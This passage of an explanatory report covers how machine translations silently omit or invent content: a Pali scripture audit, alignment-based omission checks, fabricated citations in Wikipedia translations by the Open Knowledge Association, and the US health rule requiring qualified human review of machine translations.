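| GPT-5.5 | 224 | 9 (4.0%) | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 257 | 18 (7.0%) | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 302 | 26 (8.6%) | 1.10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 420 | 116 (27.6%) | 1.06 |

The differences between GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude could be due to chance, but Grok was clearly worse.

Omission or truncation was the most common major error, with 52 of the 169 cases, followed by mistranslated doctrinal terms (35), confusion about who did what (22), additions (20) and reversed negation (18). But Grok made 48 of the 52 omissions. The other three models' most common major error was mistranslating a doctrinal term. Metzger and colleagues did not investigate why Grok left out so much.

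The models rarely failed on the same passage. Of the 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had a major error from only one model. Comparing two models' translations might therefore reveal many omissions, although the audit didn't test this. Some shared errors may also have gone unnoticed, because nobody reviewed the other models' versions of those passages if their drift was 1.5 or less.

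### Errors outside the review

The reviewers did not see the 5,597 translations with a drift of 1.5 or less. One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, checked 200 of them and found three major errors: one in the 100 with the lowest drift and two in the other 100. At rates of 1% to 2%, the 5,597 translations would contain roughly 55 to 110 major errors, compared with 169 in the reviewed group. Three errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but the total is probably not negligible.

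On 300 translations that the same researcher had judged, the panel of language models missed five of the 15 major errors and labelled five minor errors as major. Nobody outside the research team checked the human judgments.

A drift score also requires several human translations, which most people using machine translation don't have. Metzger and colleagues suggest testing models on texts that already have translations, then using the results to decide which model to trust with untranslated texts and what to check. The other checks compare the translation directly with its source.

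### Checking length

The easiest check is to compare the translation's length with the source's. It works best when a large part of the text is missing.

Yu's system, for example, once received a single fluent paragraph as the translation of a 30-paragraph chunk. The software accepted it because it wasn't empty and passed the other checks then in place. Retries had the same result, and the saved document had 600 paragraphs instead of 629.

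Yu then added a check for chunks with at least four paragraphs and 400 characters. It rejects a translation only if it has less than 70% of the source's paragraph count and less than 15% of its character count. This would catch the one-paragraph translation. But if the two languages need about the same number of characters to say the same thing, a translation could lose half its paragraphs and still pass, because it would have about 50% of the source's character count.

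Stricter length limits would catch more omissions but also reject more good translations, since translations vary in length. In the Pali audit, average length was a poor guide to omissions. Grok's translations were 6% longer than the human ones on average despite 48 omissions, while Gemini's were 6% shorter with at most four.

### A ten-sentence example

Suppose a system translates a ten-sentence German notice in a holiday cottage into English but leaves out the fourth sentence, which tells guests to open a window before they light the stove.

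| | German words | English translation | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | The key is in the box by the door. | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | Please take off your shoes in the hall. | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | Firewood is behind the house. You will find matches in the kitchen drawer. | 13 |
| 4 | 9 | (missing) | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | The stove takes about an hour to heat the room. | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | The tap water is safe to drink. | 7 |
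| 7 | 5 | The rubbish collection comes on Tuesday. | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | The nearest shop is in the village. | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | Please leave the house by ten o'clock on the day of departure. | 12 |
| 10 | 8 | Put the key back in the box. | 7 |
| Total | 80 | | 79 |

The English has 79 words for 80 in German, a ratio of 0.99. With the missing sentence, it would have had 87 words and a ratio of 1.09. A length check that accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.3 would pass both versions. Counting sentences wouldn't reveal the omission either, because the system split the third German sentence in two, so both texts have ten.

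Sentence alignment matches each German sentence to its English counterpart. The third German sentence matches two English ones, which is fine. The fourth is most similar to "The stove takes about an hour to heat the room" because both mention the stove, but that English sentence matches the fifth German one much better. The fourth therefore has no counterpart, and the check flags it.

Word alignment gives a similar result. The German word for "stove" might match "stove" in the next sentence, but the word for "window" has no counterpart in the English. Like the fact-by-fact checks on medical notes, both methods start from the source, so they can detect content missing from the output.

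### Aligning sentences

An alignment program applies a penalty for each sentence it leaves unmatched. If the penalty is too high, the program pairs a missing sentence with an unrelated one, which hides the omission, but if it is too low, the program leaves correctly translated sentences unmatched. Wang, Ding and colleagues start with a high penalty and lower it in small steps, stopping just before the program begins to leave too many sentences unmatched.

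To test this, they randomly deleted 10% of the sentences, each one whole, from existing translations in three language pairs. The program reported 5.8% of its alignments as unmatched, when the correct figure was 10%, so it must have missed about two fifths of the deletions, or more if some of its reports were wrong. On the original translations, where nothing was missing, it reported 0.7%. Because the deletions were random whole sentences, the test doesn't show how well the program finds omissions that a translation model makes itself.

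The method still responds to missing sentences more reliably than an ordinary quality score does. When Wang, Ding and colleagues removed one or two sentences from a translation and scored the rest as a single text, MetricX-24, a leading quality measure, often failed to reflect the loss, with or without a human translation to compare against.

Scripture is harder to align than ordinary prose because its verses and headings often don't correspond to sentences. Metzger tested four sentence-based alignment programs on texts in Pali, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan. The best recovered at most 77% of the human editors' matches, while methods that used a language model recovered 93–94%. For Pali, even a program that chose whole sentences perfectly could have reproduced only 70.2% of the editors' matches under strict scoring. A check that flagged every failed match would produce many false alarms on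 such texts.

### Aligning words across a whole document

Word alignment matches individual words and does not require dividing the text into sentences. It can find small additions as well as omissions in a single sentence, but it is harder to use across a whole document because the same words occur many times.

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, deal with this by narrowing the search in stages:

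1. As with single sentences, the program uses an embedding model to calculate how similar each source token is to each token in the translation.
2. The program divides both documents in half and works out which halves correspond.
3. It divides the matching parts again and repeats the process until it reaches individual tokens. At each stage, it also keeps some neighbouring text in case an earlier match was slightly off.
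4. Each source word gets a score that is high if nothing in the corresponding part of the translation resembles it. A high score suggests an omission.

They tested the scores on machine translations in which professional translators had marked omissions. The method scored an omitted word higher than a translated word 86.7% of the time for English to German and 78.8% for Japanese to Chinese, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the narrowing, the figures were 83.1% and 73.3%.

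This test measured only how well the scores rank words. Wastl and colleagues did not set a cutoff above which a word would be flagged, so the results don't show how many flags would be false alarms, a common problem when errors are rare.

They had also built the documents by joining separately annotated segments. Another test used related Swiss government documents in different languages, some with entire paragraphs missing from one version. In that test, the method's scores correlated only weakly (0.19 to 0.35) with human judgments of how much the meaning differed.

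Asking a language model to do the alignment worked much worse. With single sentences, GPT-5.4-mini had error rates between 18% and 63%, depending on the language pair. With whole documents, its error rate was at least 93% for every pair.

Repetitive texts could still cause problems. If a translation drops one of five identical refrains, each missing word has an almost perfect match in the other four. Narrowing the search to the right part of the document should help, but only if the nearest surviving refrain is far enough away. Wastl and colleagues did not test this case.

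### Retrying after a failed check

When a translation fails a check, Yu's system sends the text to other models in a fixed order, using each at most once, within a total limit of 240 seconds. If they all fail, it uses a conventional machine translation service and labels the result so that readers know its source.

If the connection breaks halfway through a chunk, the system keeps the complete paragraphs, and sometimes complete sentences, and asks the next model to continue from there. If the check finds a large omission, the system discards the whole translation of that chunk, because the surviving text may not come from the beginning. If only one paragraph of 30 survived, for example, it might be the last. A model that continued from the second paragraph would then translate the last one again and skip the first.

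Retrying can itself cause omissions. An early version of the system sometimes kept a translated sentence without working out which paragraph it belonged to. The next model then continued from the wrong place and skipped a source sentence, although the finished text looked continuous. Yu now keeps individual sentences only when the system has already matched the paragraphs before them.

Yu wrote a small set of cases to test the rules. The system correctly accepted or rejected all 14 sample outputs, and it resumed from the right place after all four simulated interruptions. But Yu did not measure how many omissions the system would catch in real translations. It would accept the cottage notice without its warning about the window, so it would not retry the translation.

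## Invented sources in translated Wikipedia articles

A translation of a Wikipedia article can add, replace or drop references as well as sentences. In January 2026, editors on English Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard discussed false references in articles from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit that pays people to translate articles between Wikipedia's language editions. The search engine Kagi (2026) has a saved copy of the discussion.

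In April, OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, gave his account in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia blog Diff. He wrote that about 80 translators had published 10,000 articles in three years. On the noticeboard, he had put the total at over 13,000, including 4,800 on English Wikipedia.

### How the translators worked

OKA's *Instructions for editors* describe the process for English Wikipedia:

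1. Choose an article and check that it has good references.
2. Paste its source code, including the references, into Claude or ChatGPT with a prompt that asks for a translation.
3. Proofread the result and check every link and reference by hand.
4. Submit the draft to Articles for Creation, where volunteers review new articles by paid editors.

The instructions warn that a model may occasionally invent content and tell translators to check briefly that each source supports its sentence, unless the source is behind a paywall. The standard prompt tells the model not to add text or omit paragraphs, but Zimmermann added this rule only in late January, after another editor suggested it on the noticeboard. OKA had also found that Gemini often summarised articles or left content out.

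Translators may also change an article on purpose. Wikipedia's language editions differ in how many references an article should have, so the instructions let translators drop unsourced passages or find new sources for them. A missing paragraph or a new reference in an OKA translation is therefore not always an error.

OKA pays by the hour. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* quotes a job posting that offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and listed an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. At 40 hours, that is two to eight hours per article. Zimmermann told the site there is no fixed quota and that some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent.

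### The La Bourdonnaye family

One OKA draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France traced the family to a lordship in Trégomar, Brittany, and cited page 147 of a book.

Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor who uses the name Chaotic Enby, looked up the cited page. It covers families from Cadelac to Cado and doesn't mention La Bourdonnaye. The family appears on page 114, but that page doesn't mention an origin in Trégomar, so correcting the page number would not have fixed the citation.

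In the finding quoted on the noticeboard, Lebleu compared the draft with the book, not with the French article. The comparison shows that the citation was false, but not where it came from. The French article could have had the same citation, a different one or none.

In his post, Zimmermann describes OKA's most serious case in similar terms, without naming the article. A translator had added content that was not in the original and cited a page unrelated to the subject. Zimmermann considers this a bad editorial decision, not a mistranslation, but accepts that the AI draft made it easier to miss.

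### Why false citations are hard to notice

Most readers of a translation assume that its references match the original's. The La Bourdonnaye citation gave them no reason to doubt this, because it named a real book and a specific page. A careful reader might have questioned the sentence about Trégomar if it had no reference, but the citation made it look as if somebody had already checked it.

A reviewer can compare the translation with the original article or open the cited source. The two checks find different errors:

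| Error | Comparing with the original article | Opening the cited source |
|---|---|---|
| A new citation that doesn't support its sentence | Finds it | Finds it |
| A citation replaced by another that does support the sentence | Finds it | Misses it |
| A false citation copied from the original | Misses it | Finds it |
| A sentence dropped along with its citation | Finds it | Misses it |

Opening every source takes a long time. One editor, Iseult, reported spending an hour trying to verify four. At that rate, checking an article with 36 references would take nine hours, about as long as OKA's translators spent on an average article in the organisation's own study. Many sources are also books that aren't online.

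Volunteers who review drafts seldom check this thoroughly. Toadspike, an editor who has reviewed OKA drafts, wrote that most are long and mostly free of problems. In an earlier case, several reviewers missed serious problems in an OKA draft before another editor found them.

### A check of five articles

Lebleu, a native French speaker, then checked five translations from French, taking them from the start of Wikipedia's list of OKA articles rather than choosing ones that looked suspicious.

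| Article | What Lebleu found |
|---|---|
| 20,000 Colombian peso note | No worrying differences |
| 1824 Saint-Louis coal mine disaster | A few changed words |
| 16 May 1877 crisis | Some offline sources replaced by others without explanation |
| 1914 French mobilization | New unsourced sentences, including one that a later paragraph contradicts |
| 1879 French Senate election | Two new sections, with a citation to unrelated pages |

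The article on the Senate election was the worst. Only half of it came from the French version. One new section cited two pages of a dictionary of ministers as its source on the voting system, but those pages are about four men who died long before the election.

Lebleu still concluded that the average OKA translation was "certainly good". Five articles are too few to estimate how often false citations occur. If one of the five has a clearly false citation, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of articles with such a citation runs from below 1% to about 72%.

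Other editors reported more additions. One translation had a passage on river transport where the French article had only an empty section. In the translation of an article about a Polish street, ordinary windows were "rounded", and architects had "built" a house that the original said they designed. The editor who found these errors doesn't speak Polish and used Google Translate. They also questioned a "glazed staircase", which other editors later decided was probably acceptable.

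### Restrictions on OKA's translators

On 23 January, an editor called asilvering proposed four rules:

1. Translators must check everything they add against the cited source.
2. A translator who receives four correct warnings within six months about content that fails verification will be blocked if editors find another example.
3. Editors may delete a blocked translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.
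4. Nobody will be blocked, and nothing deleted, for content written before the rules pass.

404 Media reported that editors had decided to restrict translators who make repeated errors but not to ban OKA's translations. It quoted the second and third rules.

The first rule had caused the most disagreement. Zimmermann supported most of the proposal, but objected that checking every offline book would make translation "effectively impossible". He wanted translators to check only the offline sources they had added themselves. Piotr Konieczny, another editor, said that Wikipedia had never required translators to verify what another language edition had already accepted. Asilvering had already told another editor that, given the concerns about invented content, editors could no longer assume OKA's offline citations were accurate.

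Some editors thought the proposal was too weak, and several wanted to stop OKA's translators from editing articles directly. Toadspike supported it but doubted that it would lead anyone to check more articles. That is a serious limitation, because editors can only warn or block translators for errors that somebody finds. OKA's own stated limit was already lower, since a second formal warning typically ends a translator's funding.

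### English Wikipedia's rules for everyone

In March 2026, English Wikipedia also restricted all editors' use of language models. Wikipedia's page on large language models calls the new rule on writing articles a "near-blanket ban". Translation is one of the exceptions, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

Wikipedia's LLM-assisted translation guideline requires translators to know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate, remove any invented content, and check the sources in the original article. The guideline applies to any translation tool that includes a language model, and editors should assume that an online tool does unless they have confirmed otherwise.

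Checking the original article's sources can catch false citations that a faithful translation would copy. But like other rules that require human review, the guideline works only if the translator does the checking.

The new policy also says that a suspicious writing style is not enough to justify sanctions, and that editors should check whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content rules. A citation to the wrong page is therefore much better evidence than a sentence that sounds like AI.

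### OKA's figures

In late 2025, OKA studied 119 translated articles in 10 language pairs, with support from Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia organisation. The study covered 1,068 hours of work and compared the AI drafts with the published articles. *Ten thousand translated articles* gives these results:

- Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication.
- Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems that the AI had introduced, and 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article.
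- Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish this output without review. The study counted what translators corrected, so it measures the quality of the drafts and not how many errors remained in the published articles. If a translator overlooked a false citation, the study would have counted it as text that needed no change.

Zimmermann also writes that editors had flagged "well under 1%" of the 10,000 articles for problems such as fabricated citations, and that most of those problems affected only a small part of the article. He argues that systematic problems would have led to mass deletions or waves of suspensions.

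The share of articles flagged depends on how many articles have been checked. Suppose editors checked 200 of the 10,000 articles and found false citations in 40. They would have flagged only 0.4% of the total, although 20% of the articles they checked were faulty. If they had checked all 10,000 and found 40 faulty ones, they would have flagged the same share. Gnomingstuff, an editor, pointed out on the noticeboard that most of the problems volunteers find in AI-written text have gone unnoticed for months or years.

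### Changes to OKA's checks

OKA now tells translators to translate a sentence only if they have manually checked that its references clearly support it. Earlier guidance gave them more discretion. The new instruction is close to the first of the four proposed rules, which Zimmermann resisted in January. He accepts that the extra checking may reduce efficiency.

The second change is a comparison by another language model. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA was starting to require translators to give a separate model the original and the finished draft, and ask it to look for discrepancies, omissions and inaccuracies. He said initial findings suggested this was "highly effective", but gave no figures. The April post describes the comparison more cautiously, as something OKA is testing.

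Such a comparison could find a citation that isn't in the original article, but not a false one copied from it. Language models also often fail to detect omissions, as the tests on medical notes showed. Zimmermann agrees that the second model isn't reliable alone and says it supplements manual review. OKA is also considering having translators review each other's work before publication.

### What the two sides dispute

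Both sides accept that some articles had fabricated citations and that some translators had clearly not read their own output. They disagree about how common this was and who was responsible.

Konieczny blamed careless individuals. The translator of the Senate election article was already under scrutiny, and different people had translated the other four articles in Lebleu's check. Zimmermann agreed that two translators had caused "quite a few of the issues" and told them to review all their earlier articles before creating new ones.

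Gnomingstuff called it a structural problem because OKA had told its translators to use AI. Other critics said OKA should have found the errors itself. Many OKA recruits had never edited Wikipedia, so they had to learn its sourcing rules while checking a model's output.

Zimmermann acknowledged on the noticeboard that he was "quite sure we will find more examples" if people looked for them. Nobody outside OKA appears to have measured the error rate on a sample large enough to settle the question. At Iseult's pace, checking 300 randomly chosen citations would take 75 hours, plus the time to find offline books. If nine were false, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 6%.

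## Human review: a US health rule and what reviewers catch

Wikipedia's guideline asks volunteers to check machine translations, but US law requires hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation of an important text. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026).

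### The three triggers

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the rule in May 2024, and it took effect that July. It is part of the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care on several grounds, including national origin.

The rule's number is 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), and its wording appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

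- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

As Nguyen (2026) points out in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, a law firm's guide for providers, many healthcare documents probably meet at least one of the three conditions. A consent form might meet all three, while a notice about visitor parking might meet none.

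eCFR's *Definitions* explains who counts as a qualified translator. The person must have shown that they can write and understand English and at least one other language. They must be able to translate accurately and impartially "without changes, omissions, or additions", and must follow translators' ethical principles, including confidentiality. The definition doesn't require an exam or certificate, but a nurse can't qualify just by claiming to know Spanish. HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to providers, explains that people's own assessment of their language skills is not enough.

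The definition covers both omission and fabrication, but it describes the translator's abilities, not the review. The regulations don't define "review" or state that the translator must compare the translation with the source. The letter gives accuracy as the purpose of the review, and a translator can hardly confirm accuracy without the source. But the letter also calls the task proofreading, which some people do by reading only the finished text.

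A translation industry standard is clearer on this point. It recommends two labels, "bilingually reviewed translation" and "unedited machine translation", according to the *MW Section 1557 Checklist 2025* (2025) from MasterWord, a language services company. With these labels, a patient or doctor would at least know whether anyone had checked the text.

### Why HHS required review

Neither the 2016 nor the 2020 version of the regulations addressed machine translation. According to the trade publication Slator, HHS had once considered banning automated translation but decided against it because a ban might stifle innovation.

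In 2024, HHS still saw "significant potential for error" in machine translation. Its published reasons include a comment about a state health department's website, where a statement that the COVID-19 vaccine was "not required" had been translated into Spanish as "not necessary". A reader could take the Spanish as medical advice rather than a statement about the law.

Some commenters on the draft rule wanted a human to check every machine translation. Insurers and other providers replied that machine translation could reduce costs in some cases. HHS compromised by requiring human review only for certain texts. For the rest, it recommends warning patients that the translation may contain errors. Such a warning might make patients more careful, but it doesn't help them identify a missing sentence.

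Commenters also asked for an emergency exception. The regulation has none for machine translation, but HHS allows some flexibility because providers only have to take "reasonable steps" to give patients meaningful access. If an ambulance worker must treat someone immediately and no other language help is available, using machine translation may be reasonable while someone finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable.

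A later check can correct a written instruction before the patient follows it again, but it can't undo a treatment decision made in the ambulance. It also requires a record of what the software produced, which the translator won't have if the app discards the conversation.

When HHS explained its 2024 rule in May, it already made an allowance for emergencies and recommended warning patients. The letter that followed in December mostly repeated both points. Nguyen, however, contrasts the letter with the rule and thinks HHS has given varying opinions on human review.

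### The rule's status in late 2026

The review duty has survived two legal changes. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity. The other provisions remain in force, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). In June 2026, HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the protections against national origin discrimination, the legal basis for the language rules. The review duty was still in the online regulations on July 20.

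Three days later, HHS changed its regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to end liability for policies that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory intent. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, explains that the change applies only to Title VI. It therefore doesn't remove the duty to review translations under Section 1557. It may still affect enforcement, because a hospital that skips a review probably wants to save time or money, not to discriminate, and HHS now has one fewer way to act against unintentional harm.

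There appears to be no published case of HHS acting against a provider for using an unreviewed machine translation. In September 2026, HHS reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its care of a deaf patient in the emergency department, but that case concerned a separate duty, which covers communication with disabled patients.

### Live spoken translation

It is less clear how the rule applies to software that translates a conversation aloud. The regulations define machine translation as "text-based", "sometimes with an option for audio input or output". That definition fits an app that transcribes speech, translates the text and reads out the result, but it fits less easily with software that converts speech directly into speech in another language, with no text in between.

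HHS wrote in 2024 that the definition covers speech as well as writing. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), an explainer from the National Health Law Program, also applies the review duty to speech-based translation. Nguyen, however, argues that the federal rules neither clearly include nor exclude AI interpreting.

Even if the duty applies, reviewing speech is difficult because a patient hears each sentence immediately and may act on it, whereas a translator can hold back a leaflet until it is correct. A reviewer would have to listen during the conversation, and a hospital with a suitable person available could have that person interpret instead.

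A separate provision may therefore matter more. It requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpretation. The interpreter must have shown proficiency in both languages and must follow interpreters' ethical principles. These requirements seem to describe a person. An app might supplement the interpreter, but a provider that offers only an app is taking a legal risk.

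Some states are adding their own rules. According to Nguyen, Texas requires providers to disclose the use of AI in health care, and California requires a disclaimer on AI communications unless a human has reviewed them. AB 1242, a California bill that was pending in May 2026, would exclude AI without human review from the state's definitions of a qualified interpreter or translator.

### A discharge instruction without its "do not"

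Suppose a patient is leaving hospital after treatment for a bleeding stomach ulcer. The hospital translates this invented instruction into Spanish:

| English source | Spanish translation | What the Spanish means |
|---|---|---|
| Take one omeprazole capsule every morning. | Tome una cápsula de omeprazol cada mañana. | The same |
| Do not take ibuprofen for pain. | Tome ibuprofeno para el dolor. | Take ibuprofen for pain. |
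| Come back at once if your stools turn black. | Regrese de inmediato si sus heces se vuelven negras. | The same |

The translation omitted the word "no", so the patient now has written advice to take a drug that can make an ulcer bleed. The language is simple, so the rule's third condition may not apply, but review is still compulsory because accuracy is essential.

Whether the review works depends on what the reviewer can read:

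| Reviewer | The missing "do not" | An added sentence, such as "Avoid coffee" | Clumsy Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator who compares both texts | Can find it | Can find it | Can find it |
| Spanish speaker who sees only the translation | Can only suspect it | Can only suspect it | Can find it |
| Clinician who reads only English | Can't find it | May notice the extra length | Can't find it |

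A Spanish-speaking pharmacist who saw only the translation would have little reason to object, because doctors often prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomach of someone who takes ibuprofen. Like the museum visitors who knew no Spanish, the pharmacist would see a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

The English-speaking doctor has the opposite problem. She knows that this patient must not take ibuprofen, and she can recognise "ibuprofeno" in the translation. But a correct translation would also contain the name, so seeing it may reassure her. She could notice a missing drug name or a changed number, at least in a language that uses familiar letters and digits.

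A translator can find every error in the table, but only by comparing the two texts carefully. A translator who reads the Spanish first and glances at the English only when something seems odd may miss the error in the second sentence. Checking the English sentence by sentence, much like the fact-by-fact checks on medical notes, makes that less likely.

### Back-translation

A clinician who doesn't know Spanish can use back-translation, which means having the translation turned back into English and comparing the result with the original. The faulty sentence should come back as "Take ibuprofen for pain", and the clinician would see that it contradicts her instruction. A dropped sentence would be missing from the back-translation too, and an added one would appear in it.

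A back-translation can hide an error in the original translation. AI systems tend to produce plausible text, so the back-translation may turn clumsy or slightly wrong Spanish into sensible English. If the clinician asks for it in the same chat as the original translation, the model still has the English source and may partly copy it. Using a separate session, preferably with a different system, avoids this copying.

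Back-translation can also hide an error when a word left in English has a different meaning in the target language. For example, a system might translate "Take one tablet once a day" into Spanish as "Tome una tableta once al día", leaving "once" untranslated. In Spanish, "once" means eleven, but a back-translation system might recognise the English word and return the original sentence.

In other cases, the back-translation is accurate but the reader misses how it differs from the original. The back-translation of the vaccine notice would probably have read "the vaccine is not necessary", which a busy official might consider close enough to "not required".

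Back-translation can also cause false alarms. A correct Spanish sentence may return with different wording, or the second system may drop a sentence that the Spanish includes. It also can't show whether patients will understand the words. HHS notes that a Spanish word can mean one thing to someone from Puerto Rico and another to someone from Mexico, and both meanings could come from the same English original.

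Back-translation catches an error only if the error survives translation back into English and the clinician notices it. If 80 of 100 errors survive and the clinician notices three quarters of those, the check finds 60. This is much better than asking the clinician to inspect Spanish she can't read, but it doesn't replace a translator.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The rule assumes that a qualified reviewer will find a translation's serious errors. Faulty drafts passed review on Wikipedia, which is one reason to doubt this. Another is that clinicians found errors in far fewer AI scribe notes than an automated reviewer did, although some of the errors it reported may have been false alarms.

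Clinicians also review replies to patients that language models have drafted. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these tools, published between 2023 and 2025. When hospitals tried the tools with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly every draft they did use needed editing.

This shows that clinicians don't simply send the text unchanged, but not how many errors they catch. The studies often measured how much text clinicians edited. By that measure, a doctor who shortens a greeting and softens a sentence has edited the text, even if they leave a wrong dose in place.

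Drafted messages also differ from translations because they don't have to reproduce a source sentence by sentence. The doctor must decide what a reply should contain from the patient's question and medical record, which makes omissions harder to define, as with clinical notes. But the doctor knows the medicine and can read the whole reply. An English-speaking doctor who approves a Spanish leaflet can't read it, and a translator who can compare it with the English may not know which mistakes are dangerous.

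A test with planted errors gives a more direct answer because the tester knows how many errors there are. A hospital could put 50 errors into translated instructions, mix the altered instructions with correct ones and send them all through its normal review. If the reviewers corrected 35 errors, their recall would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The hospital should count omissions and fabrications separately. It should also keep the usual deadlines, because reviewers without a deadline may check more carefully than they normally do.

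### The case for and against compulsory review

The main argument for the rule is that patients with limited English are least able to check a translation against its source, so someone else has to do it. Failures of language assistance can also be expensive. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a study, commissioned by their organisation, that identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases.

Opponents of compulsory review can point to its cost and the time it takes. The regulations require language assistance to be both timely and accurate, and these aims can conflict. One commenter told HHS that a small rural provider would struggle to find an interpreter at midnight on a Saturday. A translator may be just as hard to find. HHS replied that it can consider location and time when deciding whether a provider took reasonable steps.

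If no reviewer is available, the patient may go home with instructions only in English. Suppose 1,000 patients need translated instructions and 20 of the machine translations contain a dangerous error. A reviewer who catches 70% of these would catch 14 and miss six. But if 100 patients had to leave before the review was finished, all of them might go home with instructions they couldn't read. Which outcome is worse depends on how much harm unreadable instructions cause and whether patients can get the information another way.

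A qualified interpreter can often explain the English instructions aloud, by phone if necessary, and the provider can send the written translation after the review. The patient would at least hear "do not take ibuprofen" before leaving. The argument about delay is therefore much weaker where interpreters are available.

Human review helps less with languages that have few qualified translators. HHS gives the example of a patient who speaks Zapotec, an indigenous language of Mexico. If a hospital can't find anyone to interpret between Zapotec and English, it can use one interpreter between Zapotec and Spanish and another between Spanish and English. The definition of a qualified translator requires proficiency in English and has no similar provision for written text. Machine translation may also be poor in such languages, as the tests on Dinka showed, so it may be hardest to find reviewers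 for the texts that most need them.

Human translators make errors too. People who commented on the rule complained that translations were often inaccurate, incomplete or both. HHS warned that untrained interpreters, especially children, tend to omit and add content. A qualified translator should do better, but the definition of "qualified" describes a skill and doesn't guarantee a perfect result. Advice published by Becker's Hospital Review recommends that a second translator or another reviewer check translated materials, whether a person or a machine produced them. If human translations also contain silent failures, that is a reason to check both human and machine translations.

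### Reviewing everything or only the riskiest parts

A hospital with too few translators could have them check only sentences with high-risk items, meaning drugs, doses, negations and names. Suppose 100 instruction sheets of 40 sentences each contain 20 dangerous errors. Ten sentences on each sheet have a high-risk item, and 16 of the errors are in those sentences. Suppose also that a translator catches 70% of the errors in the sentences they check.

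| Review | Sentences checked | Dangerous errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence on all 100 sheets | 4,000 | 14 |
| Every sentence on 25 randomly chosen sheets | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| High-risk sentences on all 100 sheets | 1,000 | 11.2 |

When reviewers have time to check only 1,000 sentences, targeted review catches about three times as many dangerous errors as full review of a quarter of the sheets. Reviewing every sheet in full catches the most but takes four times as much work.

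The translator should choose the high-risk sentences from the English source. Software that highlighted negations in the Spanish ulcer instruction would find none, because the "no" is missing. Starting from the English, the translator would see "Do not take ibuprofen" and look for its counterpart. Automatic ranking could help decide what to review first, but passages with good scores can also contain serious errors, as the Pali translations showed.

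The four categories also leave gaps. "Come back at once if your stools turn black" has no drug, dose, negation or name, yet losing it could delay treatment for a new bleed. A hospital would need to add warning signs and instructions to seek help to the list. And because the list comes from the source, a translator who checks only the listed items could miss an invented sentence such as "You can stop the capsules when the pain goes away". To find it, the translator has to read the whole translation and check that every sentence has a basis in the English.

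Targeted review probably doesn't satisfy the US rule on its own either. The rule lets a provider decide which texts need review, but once a text meets one of the conditions, a qualified translator must review "the translation", not selected sentences. A provider could still use the high-risk list to decide what to review first, or to choose what a second translator checks after the full review.
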